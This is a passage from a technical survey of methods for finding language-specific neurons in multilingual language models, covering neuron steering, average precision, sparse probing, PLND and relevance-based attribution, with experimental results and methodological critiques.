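To test whether the neurons affect the model's writing, Kojima and colleagues fixed each one at its median value for texts in the target language. This value is usually high for the top neurons and is low for the bottom neurons, so fixing the bottom neurons suppresses activity typical of the other languages. The models then wrote 100 texts without a prompt, and a separate classifier identified the language of each. The table gives the share of texts in the target language, averaged over the six languages.

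| Model | Unaltered | Top 1,000 fixed | Bottom 1,000 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM, 564 million parameters | 9.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% | 88.3% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 12.3% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 14.5% | 15.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% |

In all three models, the average was highest with both sets fixed, which supports including the bottom neurons. In some cases, nearly all the effect came from the bottom set. Fixing BLOOM's bottom neurons for Chinese raised the share of Chinese texts from 6% to 89%, while fixing the top ones lowered it to 1%. But in XGLM, fixing the top neurons for Spanish raised the share of Spanish texts from 2% to 71%, while fixing the bottom ones raised it only to 5%.

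BLOOM also wrote German in 86% of cases and Japanese in 97%, up from zero, although its official training data includes neither language. Kojima and colleagues suspect that some German and Japanese text got into the data by accident. *Steering into New Embedding Spaces* reports similar success with both languages in a 7-billion-parameter BLOOM and offers the same explanation.

The average for LLaMA-2 does not show the model's strong bias towards English, which it wrote 83% of the time when unaltered. For the other five languages, the share rose from about 1% to 25%. A set of 2,000 neurons is also only 0.15% of LLaMA-2, compared with 0.9% of the small XGLM, so changing that many neurons is a weaker intervention in LLaMA-2.

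LLaMA-2, which had ranked last among the three models, ranked first when Kojima and colleagues tested them on translation. The prompt asked for English sentences to be translated "into a target language" without naming one. On sentences from FLORES-200, fixing the neurons' values raised the average share of answers in the chosen language from 1% to 67% for LLaMA-2, but only from 0% to 20% for BLOOM and from 0% to 8% for XGLM. LLaMA-2's answers were also real translations. Its German score on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, rose from 2.6 to 17.7 out of 100. With the German neurons fixed, XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch", and BLOOM repeated the English sentence or wrote something unrelated.

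LLaMA-2 usually followed an explicit instruction about the output language, even when neurons for another language were fixed. When the prompt told it to translate into German, fixing another language's neurons changed the output language in at most 3% of cases. Fixing the German neurons lowered the BLEU score of the German translations from 32.8 to 24.4. Chinese was the exception, as fixing its neurons made the model answer in Chinese 96% of the time when the prompt specified Japanese. Kojima and colleagues link this to the many characters the two languages share and to an unusually large overlap between their neurons in this model.

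These rates compare an altered model with an unaltered one, so they don't show how much the choice of neurons mattered. Suau and colleagues did test this for concepts such as "woman", and found that fixing the 30 units with the highest AP had a larger effect than fixing 30 random units or 30 from further down the ranking. They also found that setting expert units to zero did not remove a concept from the model's writing. A neuron with a high AP can therefore help produce a concept without being necessary for it.

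### How many neurons to fix

The choice of 1,000 neurons from each end is arbitrary, so Kojima and colleagues varied the number. The share of texts in the target language generally rose as they fixed more neurons, up to between 1,000 and 10,000 from each end. Beyond that, the text got worse until it collapsed and the classifier no longer recognised the language. The same pattern appeared across languages and models.

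In the small XGLM, 10,000 neurons from each end is about 9% of the total. The limit is far lower for single concepts; the "bird" example broke down with 200 of 414,720 units fixed. A language affects every word of a text, which may be why so many more neurons can be fixed for a language than for a single concept.

The share of texts in the right language is a poor guide to how many neurons to fix, because a text can be in Spanish and still be useless. With 1,000 neurons fixed at each end of the ranking, one of XGLM's Spanish texts only listed South American countries, several of them more than once. *Steering into New Embedding Spaces* therefore chooses a number that produces the target language while keeping perplexity low on Wikipedia text in that language. It too finds that perplexity rises as more neurons are fixed.

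### Later versions and uses

Researchers still use AP to measure how far parts of a model specialise. *NeuronMoE* (2026) extends a language model to new languages by adding "experts", which are alternative copies of a feed-forward block. After initial training that included Greek, it counts the neurons with a high AP for Greek. In the first layer, one expert had 27 such neurons out of 19,456, and the other three had none. Such a count includes only neurons with high values on Greek, because those with low values never reach a high AP.

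What a high AP means depends on which texts are labelled 1. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the method to code-mixed text, which combines two languages in one sentence. They created this text by replacing 25%, 50% or 75% of the words in French and Chinese sentences with translations into another language. In Aya-23-8B, a model trained on a balanced mix of languages, the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the last five of 32 layers, with no cluster in the early layers.

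Trinley and colleagues first took this as evidence that balanced training moves language-specific neurons towards the output. But their limitations section acknowledges that their labels separated mixed text from unmixed text, and that "code-mixing neurons" would be a better name. Word-by-word replacement also produces ungrammatical sentences, so some of these neurons might respond to odd word sequences rather than to language mixing. The result therefore doesn't contradict the pattern Kojima and colleagues found.

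Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, kept the labels but replaced AP. They objected that the original method gives no clear rule for how many neurons to take from the top and how many from the bottom. Their alternative is the correlation ratio, the share of the variation in a neuron's values that the label explains:

η² = between-group variation / (between-group variation + within-group variation)

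The two groups are the texts in the target language and all other texts. The ratio runs from 0 to 1 and is equally high whether the target language has higher or lower values, so one ranking covers both kinds of neuron but does not show which kind each neuron is. If neuron E has one fixed value on Chinese and Japanese and a lower fixed value on English and French, its ratio is 0.33 for each of the four languages. AP at least distinguishes Chinese (0.5) from French (0.15).

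With this measure, Tezuka and Inoue again found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Dutch and Italian, which are close to English, had noticeably fewer of these neurons in the early layers than Japanese and Korean. This is consistent with the weaker early-layer clusters for French and Spanish in LLaMA-2.

They mainly studied "transfer neurons", which they selected by a different criterion. One group of these neurons moves a text's internal representation towards a region shared by all languages, and the other moves it back towards a single language's region. In LLaMA-3-8B, the 1,000 strongest neurons of the second group had average correlation ratios between 0.16 and 0.25, so many of them are language-specific to some degree. For the first group, the ratio was only 0.03 for Dutch and Italian, 0.05 for Korean and 0.16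 for Japanese.

A classifier score would miss most of the first group, even though the model depends on these neurons. Tezuka and Inoue set them to zero and retested the model on questions it had answered reasonably well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for Italian fell by 0.49 from 0.64, compared with a fall of 0.04 when they switched off random neurons from the same layers. The score for Japanese, which had the highest correlation ratio, fell by only 0.15. The neurons that mattered most for answering Italian questions were nearly useless for recognising Italian, probably because they do the same work for several languages. The Italian and Dutch sets, for example, had a Jaccard index of 0.75.

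## Sparse probing for language

Average precision (AP) scores each neuron alone, so a list of the top 1,000 French neurons may contain the same information many times. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can recognise French from only k neurons. With k = 1, the result is close to a ranking of single neurons by AP. With a larger k, a neuron's value depends on what it adds to the other selected neurons.

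### The classifier and the choice of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues trained logistic classifiers of the form

P(French) = σ(b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …)

where the a's are the activations of the neurons in one layer, the w's and b are learned numbers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. At most k of the weights w may differ from zero.

The hard part is deciding which ones. A layer of the largest model in the study has 16,384 neurons, which gives about 10²⁹ possible sets of eight, far too many to try. The procedure for language therefore takes a shortcut at the start:

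1. Average each neuron's activation over each text.
2. Keep the 1,024 neurons in the layer whose averages differ most between French and other texts.
3. Choose k of these by a selection rule.
4. Train a new classifier on the k chosen neurons.
5. Measure its F1 score on texts that played no part in training.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of French texts that the classifier finds. If French makes up a ninth of the texts, a classifier that labels everything French has an F1 of only 0.2.

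Step 2 may exclude some useful neurons. The paper's main text describes the difference in averages as absolute, but the formula in the appendix keeps the sign. Under that formula, a neuron that is inactive on French and active elsewhere would rank near the bottom and be excluded before probing, even though a one-neuron probe could use it well by giving it a negative weight.

Gurnee and colleagues compared several selection rules for step 3. The simplest takes the neurons with the largest difference in averages. Another trains a classifier on many neurons, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, and keeps the k neurons with the largest weights. The most elaborate, optimal sparse probing, searches for the best set of k neurons and can prove that the set is optimal. The table gives F1 scores from the best layer for each feature and model, averaged over seven models and more than 100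 features, only a small share of which are languages.

| Selection rule | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

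The choice of rule for selecting neurons matters little, as long as some rule is used. But eight random neurons still reach 0.755, not far below the 0.83 of the best single neuron. A good score at k = 8 is therefore weak evidence that those eight neurons are special, because information about most features is spread widely across neurons.

When a probe on one neuron does nearly as well as a probe on many, a single threshold on that neuron's activation captures most of the information the larger probe can use. The layer may still contain a dozen other neurons that would do equally well. A poor score at k = 1 and a good one at k = 8 has more than one possible explanation. Each neuron might respond to many unrelated things, so that only their sum identifies French, which is known as superposition. Or each might respond to one part of French, such as its nouns or verbs. Gurnee and colleagues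 found a case of this second kind when they probed for athletes and got separate neurons for separate sports.

### Nine languages of the European Parliament

The language experiment used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, in seven sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia has the plain feed-forward block, so each neuron has only one activation. The texts came from Europarl, a collection of parliamentary proceedings. They were 28,084 passages of about 512 tokens in Swedish, Portuguese, German, English, French, Spanish, Greek, Italian and Dutch. Gurnee and colleagues took each passage from a random point in its document because the opening might reveal the speaker's country. They trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each language.

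For every model, the paper reduced k in steps from 256 to 1, each time keeping the neurons with the largest weights and retraining the probe. It plots the language scores as curves without giving the numbers. It concludes more generally that some "context features", a group that includes natural languages and programming languages, have a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, while others have one at every size.

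Even the smallest model has such a neuron for French. A probe on averaged activations can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so Gurnee and colleagues also recorded the neuron's activation on each token. It was active on French text and rarely active on text in other languages, where the exceptions were French names and words closely tied to France.

Zero-ablating this neuron caused the 8% rise in loss on French mentioned earlier, compared with a 0.2% rise for one neuron in the largest model. The loss on other kinds of text hardly changed.

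The corpus limits what these probes can establish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the speeches share a style and a set of topics, so a probe could respond to those instead of the language. Greek is the only one of the nine languages with its own alphabet, so the probes would not distinguish a neuron for Greek letters from a neuron for the Greek language. The corpus also lacks Chinese and Japanese, which share neurons in several of the studies described above.

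### What a second neuron adds

In the invented example, neurons A and D have the same activations, which are positive on 80% of French tokens and 5% of all others. Suppose the four languages are equally common and a probe must recognise French from single tokens, using only whether a neuron is active. Suppose also that neuron C, which could recognise French alone, is not available.

With k = 1, A and D tie for first place, as they do under AP. Each misclassifies 8.8% of tokens, missing 20% of the French tokens and wrongly labeling 5% of the others as French.

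With k = 2, the best probe combines A with E, the neuron for Chinese and Japanese, even though D is one of the two best individual neurons for French. D adds nothing to A because it is active on exactly the same tokens. E is useless for finding French on its own, but when A is wrongly active on a Chinese token, E is usually active too, so a negative weight on E cancels the mistake. If A and E activate independently within each language, the error falls to 7.9%.

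This makes a larger probe a poor tool for listing all the neurons of a language. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that searching for the smallest good classifier can miss important neurons that duplicate others. They suggest removing the chosen neurons and probing again, repeating as needed.

The tie at k = 1 is also a problem. If the tie-break selects D, whose output weights are near zero, a researcher who then ablates D will see no change and may conclude that the model doesn't use its French neurons, even though A, which could matter, was never tested.

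An earlier approach spreads the weight over duplicates instead of choosing between them. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) trained its probes with an elastic-net penalty, which adds two terms to the classifier's error:

penalty = α(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) + β(w₁² + w₂² + …)

Suppose the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on the signal that A and D share. Placing all of it on A gives a penalty of 2α + 4β. Giving each neuron a weight of 1 gives a smaller penalty, 2α + 2β, so the classifier keeps both. The α term still removes neurons that contribute nothing. Gurnee and colleagues use the same penalty when they reduce k in steps, but at k = 1 the classifier must still drop one of the two.

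### Two objections to ranking neurons by probes

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticised the usual way of evaluating neuron rankings. They argued that a probe's accuracy depends on the quality of both the ranking and the classifier, and that a probe may read out information that the model does not use in its own predictions.

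They tested both points in two older multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R, using grammatical properties such as tense and gender rather than language identity. Their "neurons" are the 768 numbers in a layer's output vector for each word, not the hidden units of a feed-forward block.

To test the first objection, they swapped rankings between a linear classifier and a Gaussian one, which assumes that values follow a bell curve. In nearly half of 156 combinations of language, property and layer, good rankings beat random ones, and random ones beat reversed ones. In the rest, one classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking did better than the other with its own best ranking, so high accuracy depended more on the classifier than on the neurons. The Gaussian classifier also tended to memorise which words carried which label.

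Gurnee and colleagues reply that optimal sparse probing can prove that no other set of k neurons would do better, so the quality of the ranking doesn't matter. However, the proof covers only the 50 neurons with the largest difference in averages, which they chose to keep the search manageable, and the search often hit its one-minute time limit. Their comparison of selection rules is a better answer, since it varies the neurons while keeping the type of classifier nearly constant. A small probe can also memorise very little. The first objection is much weaker at k = 1, because every reasonable classifier is then a single threshold on one number.

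The second objection is harder to answer. Antverg and Belinkov changed the values of the top-ranked neurons and counted how often the predicted word changed in the intended way, for instance from a masculine form to the feminine form of the same Spanish word. The simplest ranking, by difference in average value between classes, was often the most effective, even though it usually did worse in the probing tests. For two classes, this is the score Gurnee and colleagues use as their first filter. The best neurons for detecting a property were therefore not always the best for changing it.

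Ablation is the obvious way to check whether a model uses a neuron, and it shows that the small Pythia model uses its French neuron. But the same experiments show that zero-ablation can miss information the model uses. Setting the top 50 numbers for Spanish gender to zero in an early layer changed 1% of predictions, none of them in the intended way. Shifting the same 50 numbers towards the average for the other gender changed 49%, including 37% in the intended way.

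Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, provide the most direct evidence on language. They followed the 70-million-parameter Pythia model throughout training and fitted a separate probe to each neuron, using 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English. They found 229 neurons that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. For most of the 229, replacing the neuron's activation with its average on English text had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language.

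The model may still have used some of those neurons while they could distinguish German from English. Most could make this distinction only briefly, early in training, and had lost the ability by the later tests. Others may have had duplicates that compensated for them. Because English was the only comparison language, some may have responded to any foreign language rather than to German specifically.

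The F1 score of the most important German neuron reached 0.9 by the 13th training checkpoint and peaked at 0.97 around the 30th. But replacing the neuron's activation raised the loss on German by only 0.4% at the 20th checkpoint, compared with more than 10% at the 100th. A probe would have scored the neuron highly at both checkpoints, although the model depended on it far more at the later one.

Quirke and colleagues also found that the German neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens, and that some neurons in later layers complete frequent German three-token sequences only when it is active. The model could already predict these sequences before this dependence developed. By the end of training, replacing the German neuron's activation more than doubled the loss on sequences the researchers had chosen for their reliance on it.

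### Computing cost and newer models

Tang and colleagues did not compare LAPE with most methods that identify neurons directly, because they considered the computation infeasible. They cite two papers for this, a later one by Gurnee on neurons that recur across models and one on neurons that store facts. Sparse probes need not take that much computation. Covering the 80 layers of the largest LLaMA-2 and seven languages would require 560 probes for each value of k. These would take a little over nine hours at one minute each, the limit for the slowest rule, or under three minutes at 0.3 seconds each. These timings come from models with smaller layers and exclude running the model over the texts, which LAPE also requires.

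The Pythia results are now mainly of historical interest, since the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters and none had gated blocks. Newer work suggests that individual neurons remain good classifiers in gated models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used sparse probes to compare neurons with transcoders on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A transcoder is a trained substitute for a feed-forward block, with many more units but few active at once. The neurons matched or outperformed the transcoder in every model.

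The same paper also gives an example of a misleading probe score. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed for 1,500 two-word phrases, and the selected neurons reached an average AUROC of 0.988. But the text that most activated each neuron almost never contained the phrase, whereas for transcoder units it did in 75.6% of cases. The neurons separated the examples in the probing set but responded more strongly to something else. Similarly, a supposed French neuron could also respond to program code, and a test on parliamentary speeches would not show this.

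In a gated model, one neuron can respond to two languages with opposite signs, because the gate-up product can be positive or negative. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) describes a neuron near the end of Llama 3.1 8B that has its strongest positive values on the English word "it" and its strongest negative values on Russian nouns and pronouns. Probes for English and Russian could both select this neuron, with weights of opposite sign. For this reason, Shabalin and Piotrowski count each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign.

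Other recent work looks for small sets of units other than neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applies a version of LAPE to learned features, which are combinations of neurons that a separate network extracts. The selected features classify languages about as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) works with the vectors that pass between layers, as Antverg and Belinkov did. Its method finds a small set of dimensions that can switch the output language, using as few as 50 sentences and without training a classifier. In tests of this switching, it scored up to 12.69 points higher than the neurons of Kojima and colleagues and up to 5.87 points higher than those of Tang and colleagues.

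## Deactivating neurons and attributing predictions to them

LAPE, average precision and sparse probes can't distinguish neurons A and D in the invented example, because the two differ only in their output weights. PLND can, because it measures how much a layer's output changes when a neuron is switched off. CRANE estimates how much each neuron contributed to the model's prediction, rather than to a single layer's output.

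### The PLND score

Zhao and colleagues define the importance of a neuron on a given text as

importance = ‖ layer output without the neuron − layer output with it ‖

The double bars stand for length, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the output for all tokens. The input to the layer stays the same, so the score measures only the change in that layer. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its importance reaches a threshold ε on every text in that language.

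The "every text" rule makes the size of the set depend on the number of texts, since each additional text can only remove neurons. Zhao and colleagues used 180,000 texts for English, 50,000 for French, 30,000 for German and 20,000 each for Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Suppose a neuron has a 99.99% chance of reaching the threshold on any one text, independently of the others. It would have a 13.5% chance of passing all 20,000 Chinese texts, but only about a one in 66 million chance of passing all 180,000 English ones. A single page in the wrong language can also disqualify a neuron. The paper doesn't give a value for ε, so the sets can't be reproduced from the paper alone.

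### Scoring every neuron at once

Computed directly, the score requires rerunning the layer once for each neuron, which means about 352,000 reruns per text for the feed-forward neurons of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The shortcut follows from the fact that the block's output is a weighted sum. Neuron k contributes the term zₖvₖ, its gate-up product times its output vector. Switching the neuron off deletes this term and leaves the rest of the sum alone. The change is therefore zₖvₖ itself, and its length is |zₖ| × ‖vₖ‖. Over a text with several tokens, this becomes

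importance of k = √( zₖ(1)² + zₖ(2)² + … ) × ‖vₖ‖

where zₖ(t) is the value at token t. One run of the model supplies every z, and the lengths of the output vectors are fixed in the weights. For feed-forward neurons the result is exact. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, set out the derivation in this form, as a column of activations times a row of output weights.

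Both papers count rows and columns of weight matrices as neurons. Zeroing a hidden unit's up-projection column deletes the same term as zeroing its output row, so the two neurons get the same score. The score grows with the length of the text. If a text is four times as long and the neuron behaves the same way throughout, its score doubles, so a fixed threshold is hardest to reach on the shortest texts.

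Attention takes more work. An attention module computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token, using three weight matrices. It compares every query with every key, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one (a step called softmax), and uses the weights to average the value vectors. Columns of the value matrix are simple, because the output is a weighted sum of values and the feed-forward shortcut applies again. For column k of the query matrix, the calculation has three steps:

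1. For each pair of tokens, multiply the k-th number of one token's query by the k-th number of the other's key.
2. Subtract these products from the original scores and apply softmax again.
3. Measure how far the new attention weights differ from the old ones.

Removing column k of the key matrix deletes the same products, so that column gets the same score. In step 3, Zhao and colleagues measure only the change in the attention weights, which approximates the change in the output. If attention moves from one token to another with nearly the same value vector, the weights change a lot but the output barely changes. Chen and colleagues multiply the difference in weights by the values to get the change in the output. This also makes the query and key scores comparable to the value scores, which matters when the same threshold applies to all of them.

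The calculation can run for all columns at once, but it needs a table of token pairs for each column. For 512 tokens and 4,096 columns, that is about a billion numbers per layer.

The word "parallel" in PLND refers to this simultaneous computation, not to parallel texts (texts paired with their translations), which PLND does not need. Zhao and colleagues used OSCAR, a collection of web pages sorted by language. The pages in different languages are not translations of each other and need not cover the same topics. They picked enough pages to cover much of each language's vocabulary. The English texts contain 249,000 of 273,000 listed words, while the Chinese ones contain only 198,000 of 329,000.

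### Switching off 0.13% of the neurons

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Mistral and on Vicuna, a chat model based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The models summarised articles from the XLSum collection in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the score measured overlap with a reference summary. Switching off the neurons that PLND selected for a language, about 0.13% of the total, lowered Vicuna's average score from 26.6 to 0.37 and Mistral's from 25.8 to 0.21. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed either average by only 0.1.

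The large drop shows only that the selected neurons matter far more than random ones. A model that had broken down in every language would also score close to zero, and the comparison doesn't include how removing the French neurons, for example, affects English summaries. Random neurons are also a weak control because PLND selects neurons by the size of their effect.

A second set of tests did include English. Zhao and colleagues divided Vicuna's 32 layers into the first 8, the middle 22 and the last 2, and measured accuracy on XQuAD, a reading test. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when they switched off one language's neurons in one part of the model.

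| Neurons switched off | Change in that language | Change in English |
|---|---|---|
| German, first 8 layers | −9.6 | −1.8 |
| Chinese, first 8 layers | −10.8 | +0.2 |
| Spanish, first 8 layers | −3.3 | −1.4 |
| German, middle layers | −8.6 | −9.2 |
| Chinese, middle layers | −10.3 | −12.5 |
| Spanish, middle layers | −27.1 | −28.0 |

In the middle layers, English lost slightly more than the target language in all three cases. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is because the model reasons in English there, whatever the language of the question. If they are right, the neurons that PLND labels Spanish in those layers are not necessary only for Spanish.

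The early layers look much more selective, although the Chinese result partly reflects how the number of early layers was chosen. Zhao and colleagues tried several values on the Chinese version of the same test and kept the one that lowered Chinese scores most and English scores least. With six layers instead of eight, the loss in Chinese was 0.4 points. They did not use German results to choose the number, so the loss of 9.6 points in German, against 1.8 in English, is better evidence of selectivity.

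Zhao and colleagues also trained only the selected neurons of Mistral on 400 Wikipedia documents per language. Average scores over four tests rose by 2.2 points for Vietnamese, 2.9 for Thai, 1.7 for Arabic and 1.8 for Swahili, whereas training random neurons brought no gain. But the English score rose more than any of these, by 3.5 points, even though the training used no English text. They interpret these results as a sign that different neurons handle different languages, but the results fit at least as well with the view that many of the selected neurons also handle English.

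### The missing contrast between languages

Because PLND scores each language separately, a neuron that the model needs for every text will enter every language's set.

The number of neurons shared between languages varies between studies. Zhao and colleagues measure overlap as the share of one language's neurons that also belong to another language. This measure is asymmetric. If Spanish has 500 neurons, English has 2,000 and they share 400, the overlap is 80% of the Spanish set but 20% of the English one. In Mistral, the neurons common to all six languages made up 0.02% of the model's neurons, or roughly a seventh of a typical language's set.

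To find out whether these shared neurons are general-purpose, Zhao and colleagues left them on and switched off the rest. On school mathematics problems, switching off a language's full set had lowered scores by 8.0 points on average in the five languages other than English, without lowering the English score. Leaving on the neurons common to all six languages reduced the loss only to 7.6 points, and leaving on all those shared with English reduced it to 6.1. They conclude that the shared neurons are ordinary language-specific neurons. However, all these tests left the attention modules of the middle layers intact. Those modules contain the neurons that mattered most for English on this task, so the tests excluded the most likely place to find general-purpose neurons.

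Chen and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, added the missing comparison to PLND. They applied the method to 20 models, using 1,000 OSCAR sentences in each of six languages, and separated "shared" neurons, which PLND selects for all six languages, from "exclusive" ones. Each group made up roughly 0.3% of all neurons, so about half of the neurons that PLND assigns to a language may be assigned to all six. A neuron selected for five languages still counts as exclusive to each of them, because the formula removes only neurons selected for all six.

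The distinction matters most in newer models. In LLaMA-1 and Qwen1.5, removing shared neurons raised perplexity about as much as removing exclusive ones. In Qwen2.5, the increase was often several orders of magnitude larger for shared neurons, in all languages. If PLND were applied to such a model without the extra step, removing the resulting "French" set would severely damage the model in every language, but a test on French alone would make the set appear specific to French.

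The invented neurons show how much the threshold matters. Suppose each text has 100 tokens, and a neuron's gate-up product is 1 when it is active (3 for C on French) and 0 when it is not. The output vectors have length 1, except D's, which has length 0.01.

| Neuron | French | English | Chinese and Japanese | Assigned to, with ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | French |
| B | 1.4 | Near 0 | Near 0 | None |
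| C | 30 | 10 | 10 | All four languages |
| D | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | None |
| E | 2.2 | 2.2 | 8.4 | Chinese and Japanese |

PLND correctly keeps A and drops D. It also drops B without a separate activity floor, because two active tokens in a hundred produce only a small score. The problem is C, which passes for every language. If ε were 20 instead of 5, C would be specific to French, but A and E would be dropped. C's scores are also large because the method compares each value with zero. Comparing each value with C's average over the other languages would give 20 for French and 6.7 for each of the rest, which better reflects what C contributes to French in particular.

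### Translated calibration texts

Web pages in different languages also differ in subject and style. If the Spanish pages contain more football reports and the German ones more product descriptions, a neuron that responds to football could meet the criterion for Spanish but not for German. Using translated sentences would remove most of this problem, because researchers could score each neuron on the same content in every language and compare the scores sentence by sentence. However, translations often read differently from original writing, and far less translated text is available. The same sentence can also need many more tokens in one language than in another, which would raise PLND scores for the language that needs more tokens unless researchers correct for length.

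In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) come closest to running PLND on such text. They gave BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, the same test items in ten languages. They score a neuron's contribution by multiplying the size of its activation by the length of its output vector, then dividing by the total for all neurons in the block. Apart from the division, this is PLND's feed-forward score for a single token.

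They did not use this score to select neurons, however. For each item, they grouped neurons by whether the activation at the last token was above zero in all ten translations, in several, in one or in none. The neurons active in all ten had the highest average contribution. Wang and colleagues then zeroed each group and tested the model on XNLI, where it must decide whether one statement follows from another:

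| Group switched off | Share of neurons | German accuracy | English accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.8% | 53.8% |
| Active in all languages | 9.9% | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| Active in several | 10.3% | 40.4% | 52.9% |
| Active in one | 3.1% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| Random | 15% | 41.8% | 53.1% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%, so at 3.5% the model must have largely stopped giving valid answers. This is to be expected, since PLND does not contrast languages and the neurons with the largest effect on the output tend to be those that all languages use.

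The result for neurons active in one language is weaker evidence against language-specific neurons than it appears. That group combines the neurons of all ten languages, so each language accounts for perhaps 0.3% of the total. The grouping is also based on a single token, and a neuron can easily be active on one translation by chance. Wang and colleagues found that almost no neuron stayed in the same group across all items. PLND has the opposite bias, because it keeps only neurons that matter on every text.

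*Neural FOXP2* also uses matched sentences, in English and either Hindi or Spanish, but it tests learned features instead of neurons and increases their activity instead of deactivating them. For Hindi, it first finds features that are more active on the Hindi version of a sentence than on the English one, relative to their usual variation. It then increases each feature by three different amounts and measures how much the model's preference for Hindi rises per unit of increase. A feature that passes this test can push the model towards Hindi, but the model may still be able to write Hindi without it.

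### From one layer to the whole model

A change in one layer's output may not affect the model's prediction, because later layers may not respond to the direction of the change or other neurons may compensate for it. A small change can also have a large effect if two words are almost equally likely. Chen and colleagues define a neuron's importance by its effect on the model's final output, but they compute it with PLND and describe the change in one layer as a proxy.

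An older method estimates the effect on the prediction directly. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, start from the change in the loss, the model's prediction error, when a neuron's output h becomes zero. If the loss followed a straight line as h changed, the change would be the slope times the distance:

importance ≈ | h × (slope of the loss with respect to h) |

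Training software already computes these slopes, so one forward and one backward pass through the model give every neuron's score. Unlike PLND, the slope takes every later layer into account.

Because the formula is a linear approximation, it can underestimate the importance of neurons that make a model confident. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and a single neuron makes the right word's logit 6 higher than the other's. The model then gives the right word a probability of 99.75%, and because the loss can hardly fall further, its slope is close to zero. The formula estimates that removing the neuron would raise the loss by 0.015, but the actual rise is 0.69, because the two words would become equally likely. Xie and colleagues defend the approximation on the grounds that ReLU is piecewise linear, but this argument applies poorly to the curved activation functions in gated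 blocks.

Unlike PLND, the method of Xie and colleagues compares languages. Within each part of a translation model, the 90% of neurons with the highest average importance count as general. Each remaining neuron is assigned to every language pair in which its importance is at least 70% of its own maximum. They then retrained the model so that the assigned neurons were used only for their own pairs. The average BLEU score over eight translation directions rose from 28.87 to 30.12. But at least for this purpose, estimating the effect on the loss gained very little over using the size of the activation. Activation size scored 29.89 in the same experiment and was slightly ahead, at 36.66 against 36.58, in a second experiment with twelve target languages.

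Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *LANDeRMT*, applied the same estimate to large language models, including BLOOM. They call a neuron language-specific if its importance has high variance across languages, and assign it to the language with the highest score. Variance is a questionable choice because it grows with the overall size of the scores. A neuron with importance 10 for one language and 12 for another has four times the variance of one with 0 and 1, although only the second is specific to a language in any useful sense. *FuxiTranyu* (2024), which presents a multilingual model trained on balanced data, also uses the loss estimate to analyse the model's neurons.

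Xie et al. and Zhu et al. both computed importance on translated sentence pairs, but the content isn't matched across language pairs. The sentences are used to train and test translation, and each language pair has its own collection. An English–Greek set and an English–Finnish set can contain entirely different sentences, so differences in subject matter remain.

All of these scores also remove one neuron at a time, so they understate the importance of neurons that have duplicates. Arora and colleagues found many language-specific neurons spread through Llama 3.1 8B when it produced antonyms in several languages, but no single neuron that controlled the output language. If control is shared among many neurons, each may have a small score even though the group is essential.

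### Relevance propagation and CRANE

Le and Li use a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation to trace a prediction back to the neurons behind it. It starts with the score that the model gives to its output and divides that number among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, and so on down the model. The rule is that nothing gets lost on the way, so the relevance in each layer adds up to the same total:

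sum of relevance in layer l = sum of relevance in layer l − 1

In the basic version of the technique, each unit receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If three units contribute 6, 5 and −1 to a score of 10, their relevance is 6, 5 and −1. If two neurons supplied the first unit's input in a ratio of two to one, its 6 is split between them as 4 and 2. Attention needs special rules because softmax is not a sum. Le and Li take these rules from earlier work on transformers.

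Relevance reflects the whole path from neuron to output, so D would receive almost none. But it divides up a score and doesn't directly measure what would happen without the neuron. If two duplicates contribute equally, each gets half the credit, whether or not one would be enough.

CRANE selects neurons as follows:

1. Compute each neuron's relevance on every text and add it up over the tokens.
2. Collect these values for each language, which gives one distribution per neuron and language.
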